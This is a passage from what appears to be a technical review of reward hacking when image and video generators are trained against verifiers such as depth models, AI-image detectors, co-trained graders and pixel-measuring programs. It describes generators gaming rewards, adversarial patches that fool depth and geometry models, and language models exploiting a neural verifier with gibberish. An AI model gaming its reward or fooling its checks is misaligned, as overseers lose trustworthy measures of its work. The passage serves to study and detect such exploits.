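| GeoFlow | Depth Anything 3 | Expected and observed motion, depth, image features | Average motion 6.9 pixels, then 2.6 |
| VGGRPO | Any4D | Depth in the three worst frames, smoothness of the camera path | Dynamic degree 0.87, then 0.84 |

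Dynamic degree is a benchmark score based on optical flow, which is how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. The VGGRPO figures are for Wan2.2-5B, the larger of its two generators.

VIGOR measures error as the average distance in pixels between where a point should appear and where a tracker finds it, so dull colours don't reduce it directly. Yin and colleagues generated ten videos for each of 2,560 prompts and used the reward to pick the best and worst. They first fine-tuned a generator on high-scoring videos, then trained it to prefer the best video to the worst. The generator has less opportunity to exploit the reward than it would under policy optimization, because the videos come from a fixed collection and it can't refine an exploit over many rounds.

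Even so, the fine-tuning cut dynamic degree from 27.3% to 15.6%. Yin and colleagues write that their reward "inherently favors static frames", and they added a loss term that penalizes stillness. Dynamic degree recovered to 25.8% after the second stage, but in their comparison the extra term added only 0.8 percentage points at the strength they used. Most of the recovery must have come from the preference training itself, perhaps because it also shows the model what to avoid.

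The points come from the fifth of each frame where VGGT's attention is highest, which leaves out sky and bare ground, where matching is unreliable. Sampling the whole frame evenly lowered dynamic degree by 4.3 points. None of these studies reports a generator that learned to produce textureless surfaces to raise its verifier's score. The closest case is the blur in LoGo's local-only run.

**GeoFlow.** Ackermann and colleagues trained Wan2.1, an open video generator, with Flow-GRPO. For each pixel, they compute the flow F_rig that the camera's movement would cause in a rigid scene and compare it with the observed flow F_obs:

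E = ‖F_obs − F_rig‖ / (‖F_obs‖ + ‖F_rig‖ + ε).

The geometric score for a pixel is (1 − E)(1 − E_depth), where E_depth is the relative error in depth and both errors are capped at 1. Moving objects violate the assumption that the scene is rigid, so half of the reward comes from a second term, which uses DINOv2 features to measure whether each patch still looks like the same thing along the observed flow.

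A frozen video gets the maximum on both terms. The division in the formula partly offsets this advantage, because the same error counts for less where there is more motion. With ε at 1.5 pixels, a one-pixel wobble gives an error of 0.4 on a still background but only about 0.02 on one that moves 20 pixels.

Average motion nevertheless fell by more than 60%. The ablations suggest that depth wasn't the main cause. Training on the geometric term alone left motion at 5.8 pixels, while training on the DINOv2 term alone reduced it to 1.9. Replacing Depth Anything 3 with another depth model, Pi3X, also lowered motion, from 2.6 to 1.8 pixels, and improved the consistency scores further. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that this much rigidity reduces natural motion.

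Ackermann and colleagues argue that the drop from 6.9 to 2.6 pixels is misleading, because much of the original motion was texture drift, wobbling backgrounds and melting objects. To support this, they had Gemini 3.0 Flash rate motion quality, and the trained model beat the original in all four categories of prompt. On simple dynamic prompts, the rating rose from 6.0 to 6.5. But they told Gemini to prioritize intact shapes first and the amount of motion last, and to score a flawless still video about 5 out of 10 and a moving video with artifacts lower. The rating can therefore rise even if training removes wanted motion. The higher ratings support the claim that the remaining motion is cleaner, but they don't show that training removed only unwanted motion. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the reward may suppress acceptable motion, such as a tent waving in the wind.

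A frozen video would also do well on their held-out measures of consistency. One of these, MEt3R, uses a different geometry network and improved from 8.2 to 4.6 (lower is better).

**VGGRPO.** The depth part of this reward averages the error over the three worst frames, so a brief fault can't disappear in the average. The camera part compares each change in velocity with the velocities themselves:

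e = average of ‖a_i‖ / (‖v_i‖ + ‖v_{i−1}‖),

and the reward rises as e falls. Halving the camera's speed throughout leaves e unchanged, so a slower camera gains nothing unless it is also steadier.

This makes the small drop in dynamic degree easier to accept. An and colleagues attribute the drop to reduced camera shake, which the benchmark counts as motion. On the smaller generator, dynamic degree fell from 0.92 to 0.90, but ordinary fine-tuning on real videos, with no geometry reward, lowered it further, to 0.88. On the larger generator, two earlier methods that train on geometric preferences lowered it to about 0.76, compared with 0.84 for VGGRPO. An and colleagues also used a KL penalty, but they don't report how much it contributed.

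### Could a generator profit from the depth model's doubts?

GeoFlow has an optional setting that weights each pixel by Depth Anything 3's confidence in its depth estimate. This makes sense for real footage, where reflections and haze make depth estimates unreliable. In training, however, the generator might get a higher reward by lowering the depth model's confidence than by fixing the scene.

Suppose a melting wall fills 20% of the frame and has a geometric score of 0.2, while the rest scores 0.9. The plain average is 0.76. If haze over the wall lowers the model's confidence there to a quarter of its confidence elsewhere, the confidence-weighted average rises to 0.86, even though the wall is still melting. This assumes the program divides by the total weight, which the paper doesn't specify.

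It is unknown whether this happens in training. Ackermann and colleagues don't compare runs with and without the weighting or report how confidence changed. Such a comparison would take little extra work, since the confidence maps are already available, and a steady fall in confidence during training would be a warning sign.

For scenes with moving objects, VGGRPO uses predicted motion to remove the moving parts before building the point cloud. If the geometry model classifies a melting wall as a moving object, VGGRPO also removes the wall's points, and the penalty for the wall's changing shape may shrink.

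### Adversarial attacks on depth models

Depth models are easy to fool deliberately. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, shifted the estimated depth of a chosen object by a factor of three to four, so that a car 20 metres away appeared to be 80 metres away. Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, made patterns that produce a wrong depth wherever they are placed. They argue that the weakness is inherent, since a single image doesn't determine depth.

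Later patches were small and effective. *APARATE* (2023) reports a mean depth error of more than 14 metres, with up to 99% of the target region affected. In *SAAM* (2023), a patch covering 0.7% of the image caused a depth error of 60% over nearly the whole target. These attacks were designed for driving and navigation.

*BadPart* (2024) is a black-box attack, which makes it closer to policy optimization. On some depth models, including Monodepth2, its patches were almost as strong as white-box ones. In one example, the depth model predicted that the patched area was much farther away than it was. BadPart also made the output of an optical-flow network unusable, and GeoFlow's reward also depends on such a network.

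Wrong depths don't by themselves raise a reprojection reward, and errors that change from frame to frame lower it by making the frames disagree. The generator would gain from an adversarial pattern only if the pattern cancelled a real inconsistency. For example, if a wall jumps from 5 to 6 metres away between two frames, a pattern in the second frame would have to bring the estimated depth back to 5. That shift is small for these attacks, but the pattern has to fit the scene and the viewpoint. In LoGo, the wall's displaced texture would still add to the colour error.

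Adversarial changes can disrupt a geometry model across several views at once. In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to make barely visible changes to a set of views that severely disrupt VGGT's reconstruction. A single fixed pattern for all scenes was ineffective, so the changes had to depend on the scene. The network produces them in one pass, and a video generator could in principle learn to do the same. However, they trained their network only for this purpose and used VGGT's gradient to do it.

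That attack aimed to shrink VGGT's point cloud towards a single point, which could also raise some rewards. LoGo and VGGRPO measure depth error as a plain difference, so reconstructing the same flawed scene at half the size also halves the error, unless the code rescales the scene first. GeoFlow divides the error by the depth, and VIGOR measures it in pixels, so neither has this weakness.

None of the four training studies reports a pattern that a geometry model mistakes for a stable scene. But An and colleagues found that ordinary geometry models are fragile on generated video. When they added slight random noise to compressed videos before decoding them, a geometry model's estimates of the camera's movement became much less accurate, although the frames looked almost the same. Their own version, which reads the compressed video directly, stayed fairly stable. Random noise is a much weaker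 test than a pattern found by optimization, so this doesn't show that their version would resist a generator trained against it.

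## Detectors of AI-made images and co-trained graders as the reward

A generator can draw a tie or spell "OPEN", so a high score from an object detector or a text reader can be correct. A detector of AI-made images estimates whether a picture came from a camera or a generator. Every picture it scores during the generator's training came from a generator, so a verdict of "real" is always an error. The people who run the training want pictures that look like photographs, so they treat these errors as a sign of success.

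The true property T(x) could mean "came from a camera", in which case every pass is a false accept, or "looks like a photograph to a careful person", in which case some passes are correct. Only the second meaning is useful here, but no detector was trained to measure it. A held-out detector is also harder to interpret than usual, because its verdict of "real" is wrong too under the first meaning.

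### RealGen's reward

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RealGen*, trained FLUX.1-dev to avoid the "overly smooth skin" and oily shine that make many generated portraits look fake. Their reward has three parts:

- The semantic detector, Forensic-Chat, is a vision-language model that looks for visible signs such as greasy skin, faulty hands and unnatural background blur. Its score is the probability of the answer "real", relative to "real" and "fake" together.
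- The feature detector, OmniAID, also responds to traces that people can rarely see, such as abnormal noise and frequency patterns. Its score is 1 minus the probability of "fake".
- The text-alignment term is the similarity between the picture and the prompt according to Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for longer texts. It discourages the generator from ignoring the prompt to make a more realistic picture.

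The program standardizes each of the three scores within the batch, as GRPO does with a single reward, and adds the results. This gives the graders equal influence even if their scores have very different ranges. Standardizing also magnifies small differences between images, as it does with other graded rewards.

Ye and colleagues also used the reward to train a language model that rewrites short prompts into more detailed ones. For the image generator, they scored fully denoised images, because the noisy and blurry ones that reinforcement learning often produces had misled the detectors.

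### Scores from graders outside the reward

The next table shows results on RealBench, the researchers' own benchmark, which has captions from 1,000 real photographs. The detector scores are average probabilities, in percent, that the images are real. GPT-5 looked for artifacts in single images and, in a separate test, chose the more realistic picture from pairs of a generated image and a real photograph.

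| Grader | Part of the reward | FLUX.1-dev | RealGen | RealGen with rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat | yes | 40.9 | 70.6 | 80.8 |
| OmniAID | yes | 21.3 | 37.9 | 47.2 |
| Effort, another feature detector | no | 14.9 | 31.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5, single images | no | 43.0 | 92.8 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5, chosen over a real photograph | no | 12.6% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| HPSv3, human preference | no | 13.58 | 13.61 | 11.11 |

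Without rewritten prompts, the scores from Effort and OmniAID both rose by 17 points. If the generator had only learned patterns that fool OmniAID, Effort's score should have risen less. Ye and colleagues conclude that the generator learned realism that generalizes beyond the reward models. Training with human-preference models as the reward lowered Effort's score, to 12.8 with PickScore and 11.5 with HPSv2.1.

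The reward may not be the only reason the pictures look more photographic. Before reinforcement learning, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the generator, mainly on real images, which could have had this effect by itself. The comparison with the preference-trained versions would rule out this explanation if those versions had the same fine-tuning, but the paper doesn't say whether they did.

### More photographic, or only better at passing

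Effort's score is a poor measure of how realistic a picture looks. GPT-Image-1 scored only 5.7, below the 8.4 for SDXL, a much older generator. Yet GPT-5 chose GPT-Image-1's pictures over real photographs 34% of the time and SDXL's only 9%. Effort probably responds largely to traces that have little to do with visible quality, so RealGen's higher score could reflect fewer such traces, better-looking pictures or both.

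Other detectors have similar problems. *Beyond Artifacts* (2025) tested several published detectors on a standard benchmark with 17 image generators. Balanced accuracy, which is 50% for random guessing, averaged 85.0% for FatFormer, 72.5% for UnivFD, 53.1% for NPR and 50.3% for SAFE. When a detector is close to guessing, its verdict of "real" gives almost no information about the picture. Even FatFormer was close to guessing on images from Midjourney, at 54.4%.

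GPT-5's judgements are more relevant because they concern what is visible. However, both GPT-5 rows in the table depend on the same model, and general-purpose vision-language models report many defects that people don't see. A win rate of 50% against real photographs could mean that the pictures are indistinguishable from photographs, or that a person could tell them apart but GPT-5 can't. HPSv3, whose training data included real photographs, gives some reason for doubt because it rated the version with rewritten prompts well below the original model.

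Ye and colleagues mention human evaluations in their supplementary material, but their main argument relies on automatic graders. The best evidence would be a blind comparison of pictures from the original model, pictures from the trained model and real photographs, all for the same captions. If the detectors' scores have risen but people can't see an improvement, most of the gain is invisible. It would also help to know how the detectors score the real photographs, because an average of 31.7 from Effort would be impressive if real photographs got 40, but not if they got 95.

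*Diagnose-to-Generate* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides this kind of evidence for another detector. Their detector, ARGUS, draws boxes around structural defects such as malformed hands, and training lowers the reward only inside those boxes. This requires the same spot to show roughly the same thing in every image of a group, so the images share their early denoising steps and differ only in the later ones. The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev. HumanRefiner is a separate defect detector not used in training. The last two columns show how often a judge preferred each model's pictures, with the original model as the 50% reference.

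| Model | Free of defects, ARGUS's benchmark | Free of defects, HumanRefiner | Preferred by GPT-4.1 | Preferred by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.2% | 42.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Flow-GRPO, one score per image | 69.5% | 44.5% | 43.6% | 42.1% |
| ARGUS, local rewards | 85.6% | 74.8% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

The human study was double-blind and covered 300 pairs of images, with three expert raters per pair. A separate check excluded images that omitted or hid the requested body part, so the generator couldn't improve its score by keeping hands out of view. All four measures agree, which makes it hard to attribute the gain to a weakness of ARGUS. ARGUS's benchmark would not be enough on its own, as the Flow-GRPO row shows. Flow-GRPO's score on that benchmark rose by 7 points, but its improvement on HumanRefiner was small and people preferred the original model.

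Developers already use detectors of AI-made images to train released generators. *Z-Image* (2025) lists AI-content detection as one of three things its reward model measures, and *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists a detector as one of four reward models. People rated LongCat-Image's pictures as more realistic than those of Qwen-Image, another open generator, and slightly more realistic than those of the commercial Seedream 4.0. But its developers also pursued realism in other ways, such as limiting artistic pictures to about 0.5% of the early training data, so the ratings don't show how much the detector helped.

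### Updating the grader during training

RealGen's detectors stay fixed, so the generator can exploit any weakness in them throughout training. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Adv-GRPO, which trains the grader as well as the generator. Mao and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 3, with PickScore, the human-preference model, as the initial grader. The program compares PickScore's average score for the generated images with its average for a set of high-quality reference images. If the generated images score higher, which Mao and colleagues take as a sign of possible reward hacking, the program trains the grader to score the references high and the generated images low. The generator then continues training with the updated grader.

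This closely resembles a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator and a second network, the discriminator, train against each other. The discriminator D learns to tell reference images from generated ones by maximizing

average of log D(x_ref) + average of log(1 − D(x_gen)),

and the generator learns to make images to which D gives a high value. An ordinary GAN trains the generator through the discriminator's gradient, whereas Adv-GRPO uses only the scores. Its grader also starts out with some knowledge of human preferences, while a GAN's discriminator usually starts from scratch.

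The formula explains why a moving grader can close a loophole. Suppose a certain kind of image makes up a share p_ref of the references and p_gen of the generated images. The best value of D for it maximizes p_ref·log D + p_gen·log(1 − D), which gives

D = p_ref / (p_ref + p_gen).

If 5% of the generated images contain a blotch of stripes that the old grader scored highly, and no reference image does, the co-trained grader's optimal score for the blotch is 0, so it no longer earns a reward. Faults that a fixed detector ignores also get low scores if they are more common in the generated images than in the references. If broken rackets appear in 5% of the generated images and 0.5% of the references, their optimal score is about 0.09. A correct image that is equally common in both sets gets 0.5.

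### Why loopholes can remain

No real grader reaches these ideal values. Mao and colleagues retrain only the last two layers of PickScore's image network, which may not be enough to separate every trick from good images. The grader also can be trained against a trick only after the generator has produced it, and Adv-GRPO updates PickScore only when the generated images' average score exceeds the references' average. If the references average 0.8, ordinary generated images score 0.7 and images with a trick score 1, the trick could spread to a third of the generated images before triggering an update.

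Later updates to a co-trained grader may also undo what it learned about a trick, because once the generator stops using the trick, new training examples no longer contain it. Kim and Sim's flattened reward avoids this because its grader stays fixed, but tricks that work on a broad range of images would still succeed. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes another defence, GARDO, which is based on the assumption that reward hacking often happens where the reward model is uncertain. GARDO should help with unfamiliar images, but not with images to which the grader confidently gives the wrong score.

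According to the appendix of Mao and colleagues' paper, the generated images scored higher than the references throughout training. By their criterion, this is a sign of possible reward hacking. It would be less worrying if the plotted scores come from the original PickScore, since updating a copy of the grader doesn't change the original's scores.

Another drawback of the ideal grader is that it would score images on whether they look like the references, rather than whether they match the prompt. If the references never include slanted lettering, D is 0 for slanted signs, even correct ones.

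### Human ratings of Adv-GRPO

Twelve expert raters compared pairs of images on quality (fidelity, coherent structure and the absence of artifacts), aesthetics and how well they matched the prompt. The table gives the share of comparisons that Adv-GRPO won, or only "won" or "lost" where Mao and colleagues describe a result without giving the percentage in the text.

| Adv-GRPO's reward | Compared with | Quality | Aesthetics | Match with prompt |
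|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 70.0% | won | won |
| PickScore | Stable Diffusion 3 | lost | 72.6% | – |
| OCR | Flow-GRPO | won | 85.3% | won |
| OCR | Stable Diffusion 3 | – | lost | 77.6% |

The first row is good evidence that updating the grader helps. The two trained models had nearly the same PickScore, 22.78 for Adv-GRPO and 22.82 for Flow-GRPO, up from 21.70 before training. People still preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality 70% of the time, so PickScore didn't capture a difference that people could see. Each comparison used 100 prompts, which puts the margin of error at about 9 percentage points. The number of judgements per pair of images is less clear, because the main text implies 12 and the appendix 3.

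The Flow-GRPO baseline seems to have had no KL penalty, since Mao and colleagues list a version with one separately. The version with the penalty reached only 21.84 on PickScore, and they report that its pictures looked worse. They don't give human ratings for it, so the 70% shows an advantage only over training without the penalty.

The 85.3% is not evidence for a moving grader at all. Mao and colleagues considered OCR scores unsuitable for adversarial training, because they are rule-based and not differentiable. They kept the OCR reward fixed and combined it with a second score:

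R = λ·R_OCR + (1 − λ)·similarity to a reference image,

where CLIP measures the similarity. The second term rewards the scenery that an OCR reward ignores, which probably explains the better aesthetics. Text accuracy was 0.91 with and without it.

Neither method removed all the damage, as the losses to Stable Diffusion 3 show. With PickScore as the reward, the trained model's pictures were more attractive than the original's but had lower quality. With OCR as the reward, they matched the prompt better but were slightly less attractive. Mao and colleagues attribute these declines to remaining biases in the two rewards.

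### DINO features as the grader

To avoid those biases, Mao and colleagues replaced PickScore with DINOv2, the general-purpose vision network that Zhang and Liu used to measure variety. They kept its weights fixed and trained a small classifier on its features to tell reference images from generated ones. The classifier scores the whole image and a random selection of small patches, and the reward combines the two scores with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They updated the classifier ten times for each generator update, without waiting for the generated images to outscore the references.

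This version beat Stable Diffusion 3 on all three criteria, with 72.4% of the votes for aesthetics. It also won 93.5% of the quality comparisons against Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore. To test whether updating the classifier mattered, Mao and colleagues trained another Flow-GRPO model on plain DINO similarity, which has no classifier to update. The adversarial version won 66.3% of the comparisons against that model on quality and 75.2% on aesthetics.

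The reward contained no object detector or text reader, but GenEval rose from 0.61 to 0.69 and text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.69. These gains are therefore unlikely to come from exploiting errors in these two graders. They are also much smaller than the gains from training on the graders directly, which raised text accuracy to 0.91.

This reward favours different images depending on the references. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, the generator learned to draw in an anime style. In the main experiments, the references were pictures from Qwen-Image, so the generator was learning to imitate another generator. Ye and colleagues criticize Qwen-Image for overly smooth skin, and GPT-5 chose Qwen-Image's pictures over real photographs only 18% of the time. Nothing in such references would train a classifier to penalize smooth skin, and it may even reward it.

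## Replacing the neural verifier with a program that reads pixels

Nearly every reward described so far depends on a neural network. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han et al., 2026) trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a reward that uses none. The verifier is a set of Python functions that measure coloured shapes in the picture. After training, the generator also scored higher on GenEval and on text rendering, although the reward used neither GenEval's detector nor an OCR model.

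A program can grade these pictures because they are simple. A typical prompt begins "Place the purple circle below the yellow square", followed by a request for a plain pale pink background with no other coloured objects. A generator program makes each task by placing shapes on a canvas, listing requirements that the result meets, and writing the prompt from that list, so every task has at least one correct answer. The 46 kinds of requirement cover colour, shape, number, position, size and contact.

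### From pixels to shapes

The verifier works in five steps:

1. Estimate the background as the median colour along the image's edge, and ignore pixels that resemble it.
2. Sort the remaining pixels by hue into eight colours, which gives one mask per colour. Remove isolated specks and fill small holes.
3. Join neighbouring pixels in each mask into connected regions. Each region is a candidate object.
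4. Measure each region's outline and convert the measurements into scores for circle, square and triangle. One measurement is the share of its bounding box that a region fills, which is about 79% for a circle, 100% for an upright square and 50% for a triangle.
5. Match the regions to the requested objects by colour and shape, then check the requirements.

For "left of", the program computes δ, the average horizontal position of the second group of objects minus that of the first. The check passes if δ is at least a margin m. An image that fails gets partial credit of δ/m, or 0 if δ is negative. Suppose a red circle should be left of a blue square in an image 512 pixels wide, and m is 24 pixels, the code's default for the corresponding "below" rule. If the circle is at 200 and the square is at 210, δ is 10, so the check fails with a credit of 0.42. If the square is at 230, δ is 30 and the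 check passes.

### Why the penalty multiplies

On the benchmark, an image is correct only if it passes every check. Training uses a graded reward, which starts from a weighted sum. For a task with a relation, the sum is

0.55·objects + 0.15·relations + 0.15·forbidden content + 0.10·surplus shapes + 0.05·background.

By itself, this sum would reward a generator for meeting the easy requirements and ignoring the rest. Li and colleagues therefore multiply it by several penalty factors. The factor for counting is 0.10 + 0.90·(count score), and the one for relations is 0.25 + 0.75·(relation score). Separate factors penalize extra shapes and forbidden content. The table applies the formula to "a red circle left of a blue square", assuming that missing objects score zero.

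| Image | Weighted sum | Penalty factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle on the left, square on the right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circle on the right, square on the left | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Blank canvas in the right background colour | 0.30 | 0.025 | 0.01 |

The program's reward separates a partial success from a full one much more sharply than Flow-GRPO's detector reward, which gives 0.75 to an image that has both objects in the wrong arrangement. The training also divides advantages by the standard deviation across the whole batch of 768 images rather than within each group, so tiny score differences within a group of failures are less likely to produce a strong training signal.

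### Training on coloured shapes

Li and colleagues used Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty to train one model on easy tasks, each with at most one kind of requirement beyond colour, shape and number. Over about 2.3 million generated images, its accuracy on 10,000 benchmark tasks rose from 2.8% to 28.3%. A second model, trained on tasks as varied and difficult as the benchmark's, reached 46.6%. On the hardest fifth of the tasks, the first model solved 1.4% and the second 21.8%, so training on easy scenes helped little with crowded ones.

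They trained other copies on GenEval 2, on the OCR reward, and on mixtures. The next table gives the main results. Only the scores in the first row come from the shape verifier.

| Score | Original | Easy shapes | Full range of shapes | GenEval 2 | OCR | OCR and easy shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape tasks | 0.028 | 0.283 | 0.466 | 0.039 | 0.036 | 0.247 |
| GenEval | 0.616 | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.688 | 0.625 | 0.678 |
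| GenEval 2 | 0.237 | 0.268 | 0.360 | 0.454 | 0.225 | 0.252 |
| OCR | 0.476 | 0.587 | 0.536 | 0.501 | 0.962 | 0.941 |
| PickScore | 0.841 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.844 | 0.846 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.300 | 0.294 | 0.291 | 0.297 | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| HPSv3 | 7.689 | 8.275 | 7.997 | 8.289 | 7.601 | 7.765 |
| CLIPScore | 0.956 | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.974 | 0.960 | 0.969 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.517 | 5.483 | 5.472 | 5.523 | 5.477 | 5.488 |
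| ImageReward | 0.929 | 1.114 | 1.109 | 1.110 | 0.994 | 1.087 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.636 | 0.641 | 0.636 | 0.635 | 0.633 | 0.636 |

The OCR-trained model doubled its text score, while its HPSv2.1, HPSv3, aesthetic and GenEval 2 scores fell slightly. The GenEval 2 drop equals one prompt out of the 80 in the test set. The model trained on easy shapes also scored somewhat lower on HPSv2.1 and the aesthetic score. The clearer difference is that training on shapes improved other skills, while training on text improved little except text. This doesn't show that programs are better graders than neural networks, because the two runs also used different prompts.

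Three annotators compared the easy-shapes model with the original on 160 natural prompts. They preferred the easy-shapes model 71.6% of the time, with a 95% interval of 65.9% to 77.1%. The preference was weakest on GenEval prompts, at 62.9%, and strongest on GenEval 2 prompts, at 78.8%. Li and colleagues didn't run the same comparison for the OCR-trained model.

Shape tasks also helped when added to other rewards. Every score in the table was higher when training prompts were split evenly between GenEval 2 and the easy shapes than with GenEval 2 alone, although several differences were tiny. Annotators preferred the mixture 58.6% of the time.

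### Gains on graders that the reward never used

The easy-shapes model gained 0.11 on GenEval and on text rendering. As with Mao and colleagues' DINO-based reward, training did not reward the model for fooling the graders that produced these scores, so the gains are much stronger evidence of better images than equal gains would be in a model trained on those graders.

The gains also appeared in skills needed to draw the shapes. Compared with the model trained on GenEval 2, whose prompts name real objects, the easy-shapes model scored 0.150 higher on GenEval's position prompts and 0.103 higher on counting. Learning to put the first object on the left could help with a prompt about a dog and a tie, whereas false circles that pass the colour-mask check could hardly help.

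However, some of the GenEval gain may come from simpler images that are easier for the verifier to score, because the shape tasks teach the generator to draw separate objects on a plain background. The text gain is harder to explain, because the shape tasks don't involve drawing letters. Clean edges and emptier scenes might help the generator form letters, help the OCR model read them, or both. People preferred the trained model's images on 69.6% of the text prompts, but they were choosing the better picture and not checking its spelling.

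The DINO-based reward produced similar gains on both graders, so part of each score may rise whenever training makes a generator's pictures cleaner and more coherent. Flow-GRPO, which trained directly on the GenEval checker, gained almost three times as much as training on the shape tasks did. The difference could come from practice with real objects as well as from fitting the detector, so we can't use it to estimate how much of Flow-GRPO's gain was false.

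### The same training with a program and with a neural judge

*VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of grader more fairly, using video. Xu and colleagues wrote programs to score 100 visual puzzles, such as mazes and colour sequences, using colour masks, outlines and, for some labels, OCR. They then ran the same reinforcement learning twice, changing only the reward. The score rose from 0.470 to 0.548 with the programs and to 0.508 with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge.

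Those final scores also came from the programs, which favours the model trained on them. Human votes on pairs of videos give the programs' scoring some independent support. The programs matched just over 60% of individual votes and GPT-5.5 matched 54%, while the highest possible match was 77% because people disagreed with each other. So the programs seem to judge these puzzles better than GPT-5.5 does, though far from perfectly.

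*Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious failure of neural judges. The generator learned to make convincing maze videos that satisfied a vision-language model without solving the maze. Training was stable when the reward was computed by tracking the moving ball and comparing its path with the correct one. But this reward is a sum that includes a term, weighted 0.2, for keeping the maze unchanged, so a video in which nothing moves would still score 0.2. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in its maze reward by multiplying a score for connecting start and goal by a score for respecting the walls.

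*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found a similar difference between neural and rule-based verifiers in mathematical reasoning. Language models learned to exploit a fine-tuned neural verifier, mostly with single symbols or gibberish, while training with a rule-based verifier stayed stable.

### A flat vase

The shape verifier handles eight colours, three shapes and plain backgrounds. It can't check for a dog, because nobody knows how to write a short list of pixel measurements that picks out dogs. That is why researchers use neural detectors, which a program like this can supplement but not replace.

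The narrow training material also affects the generator's style. When Li and colleagues gave the easy-shapes model a natural prompt for a vase, it drew a flat shape without shading. They connect this with the model's lower aesthetic and HPSv2.1 scores. The model trained on both GenEval 2 and easy shapes drew the vase with shading, and both scores recovered.

The verifier's rules may encourage flat colour. In one published example, an untrained generator drew a circle that shaded from purple into pink. The program's purple mask covered only the upper part, which scored highest as a triangle, at 0.62. A generator can avoid such errors by filling each shape with one even colour, so it may simplify its images to suit the verifier even when the verifier isn't a neural network.

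### False accepts in a pixel program

Several false accepts follow from the published rules:

- "Left of" compares averages. With red circles at 100 and 300 and a blue square at 230, the circles average 200 and the check passes, although one circle is to the right of the square. A separate rule covers prompts that require all the circles to be on the left.
- To count touching objects, the program treats a region with about twice the area of one object as two objects. It could therefore count one small circle and one large circle as three circles.
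- The shape check is lenient. A region needs a score of only 0.40 to pass as a circle or square and 0.20 to pass as a triangle. In another published example, a green circle with a tail growing out of it still scored 0.69 as a circle. The program rejected that image as a whole, but its shape score was high enough to pass.

Like the broken tennis rackets that Grounding DINO accepts, the circle with a tail is a malformed object, not an adversarial artifact. Adversarial artifacts are less likely with this program than with a neural detector, because anything it accepts as a red circle must be a connected region of roughly red pixels with a roughly round outline, which most people would also see as a red circle. The features that lead a neural detector to report a tie have no such obvious connection to what people see.

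People can also read the program's rules and look for loopholes before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes automating this search by fuzzing, or feeding a verifier many odd inputs to find wrong ones it accepts. Its examples come from text and code, such as a checker that runs only the tests the model can see. For the shape verifier, one could draw circles of many sizes and check whether the program ever miscounts them.

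### How Li and colleagues validated the verifier

For each of the 10,720 benchmark tasks, Li and colleagues confirmed that the program accepts a correct reference image and rejects the same image when one requirement changes. They also ran thousands of smaller tests, including some on blurred, compressed and touching shapes. These tests can catch coding errors, but they mostly use images the researchers constructed.

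Human labels are more informative about generated images. In the larger of two audits, an annotator judged one requirement in each of 512 images without seeing the program's verdict. The program agreed with 454 of the 508 clear labels, or 89.4%. Li and colleagues then used this audit to adjust the program, and agreement on the same labels rose to 94.7%. Because those labels influenced the adjustment, 89.4% is the better estimate for new images. Neither figure separates false accepts from false rejects.

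For whole images, false rejects are probably more common than false accepts. One wrongly failed check is enough to reject a correct image, but the program accepts a faulty image only if it misses every fault.

Random errors at this rate would do little harm. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy verifiers, errors scale GRPO's training signal by

1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

where ρ⁺ is the share of incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct outputs that it rejects. If both were 10%, the signal would shrink by a fifth but still point in the right direction. This assumes that the error rates stay fixed, and a generator that learns to exploit false accepts raises ρ⁺ as it trains. The larger audit could help to test for this, because two of its four generators had already trained on earlier versions of the reward. Li and colleagues report only the combined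 agreement for all four.

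## Tests that separate a fooled verifier from a better image

Each training study described so far ran some of the six checks below, but none ran all of them. Zhang and Liu's run is the best documented, but it lacks the most direct check, which is to score the images with a different detector. They scored more than 180,000 images, all with the detector that had supplied the reward.

The six tests can share one set of images. A team picks prompts that weren't in the training set and generates several images per prompt from both the original and the trained model, using the same seeds. One image per prompt gives a noisy score. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a study of self-improving image generators, estimates that chance alone moves Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's benchmark score by about 1.3 points with one image per prompt and by 0.6 points with four. The team should also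 save the verifier's boxes, confidences or recognized text, because the score alone doesn't show what produced it.

| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| People label accepted images | False accepts of every kind | Wrongly rejected images, very rare tricks |
| A held-out verifier scores the same images | Tricks that work on only one verifier | Mistakes that both verifiers make |
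| The verifier re-scores slightly altered images | Fragile pixel patterns | Robust patches, malformed objects |
| Reward plotted against a separate quality score | Blur, flatness and other general damage | A small trick in an otherwise good picture |
| Best of k images from the original model | Gains that selection alone could produce | False accepts the original model already makes |
| Variety across seeds | Repetitive layouts | Whether the content is correct |

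### Human labels on accepted images

The team draws a random sample of accepted images from each model, mixes them, and asks people whether each image shows what the prompt requested. *GenOlympiad* (2026), an image-generation benchmark, is a good example of how to do this. Its 41 annotators answered 365 questions without seeing the generator's name or the automatic answers. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer was used. Blinding will work less well for trained generators, because annotators may learn to recognize their plain backgrounds.

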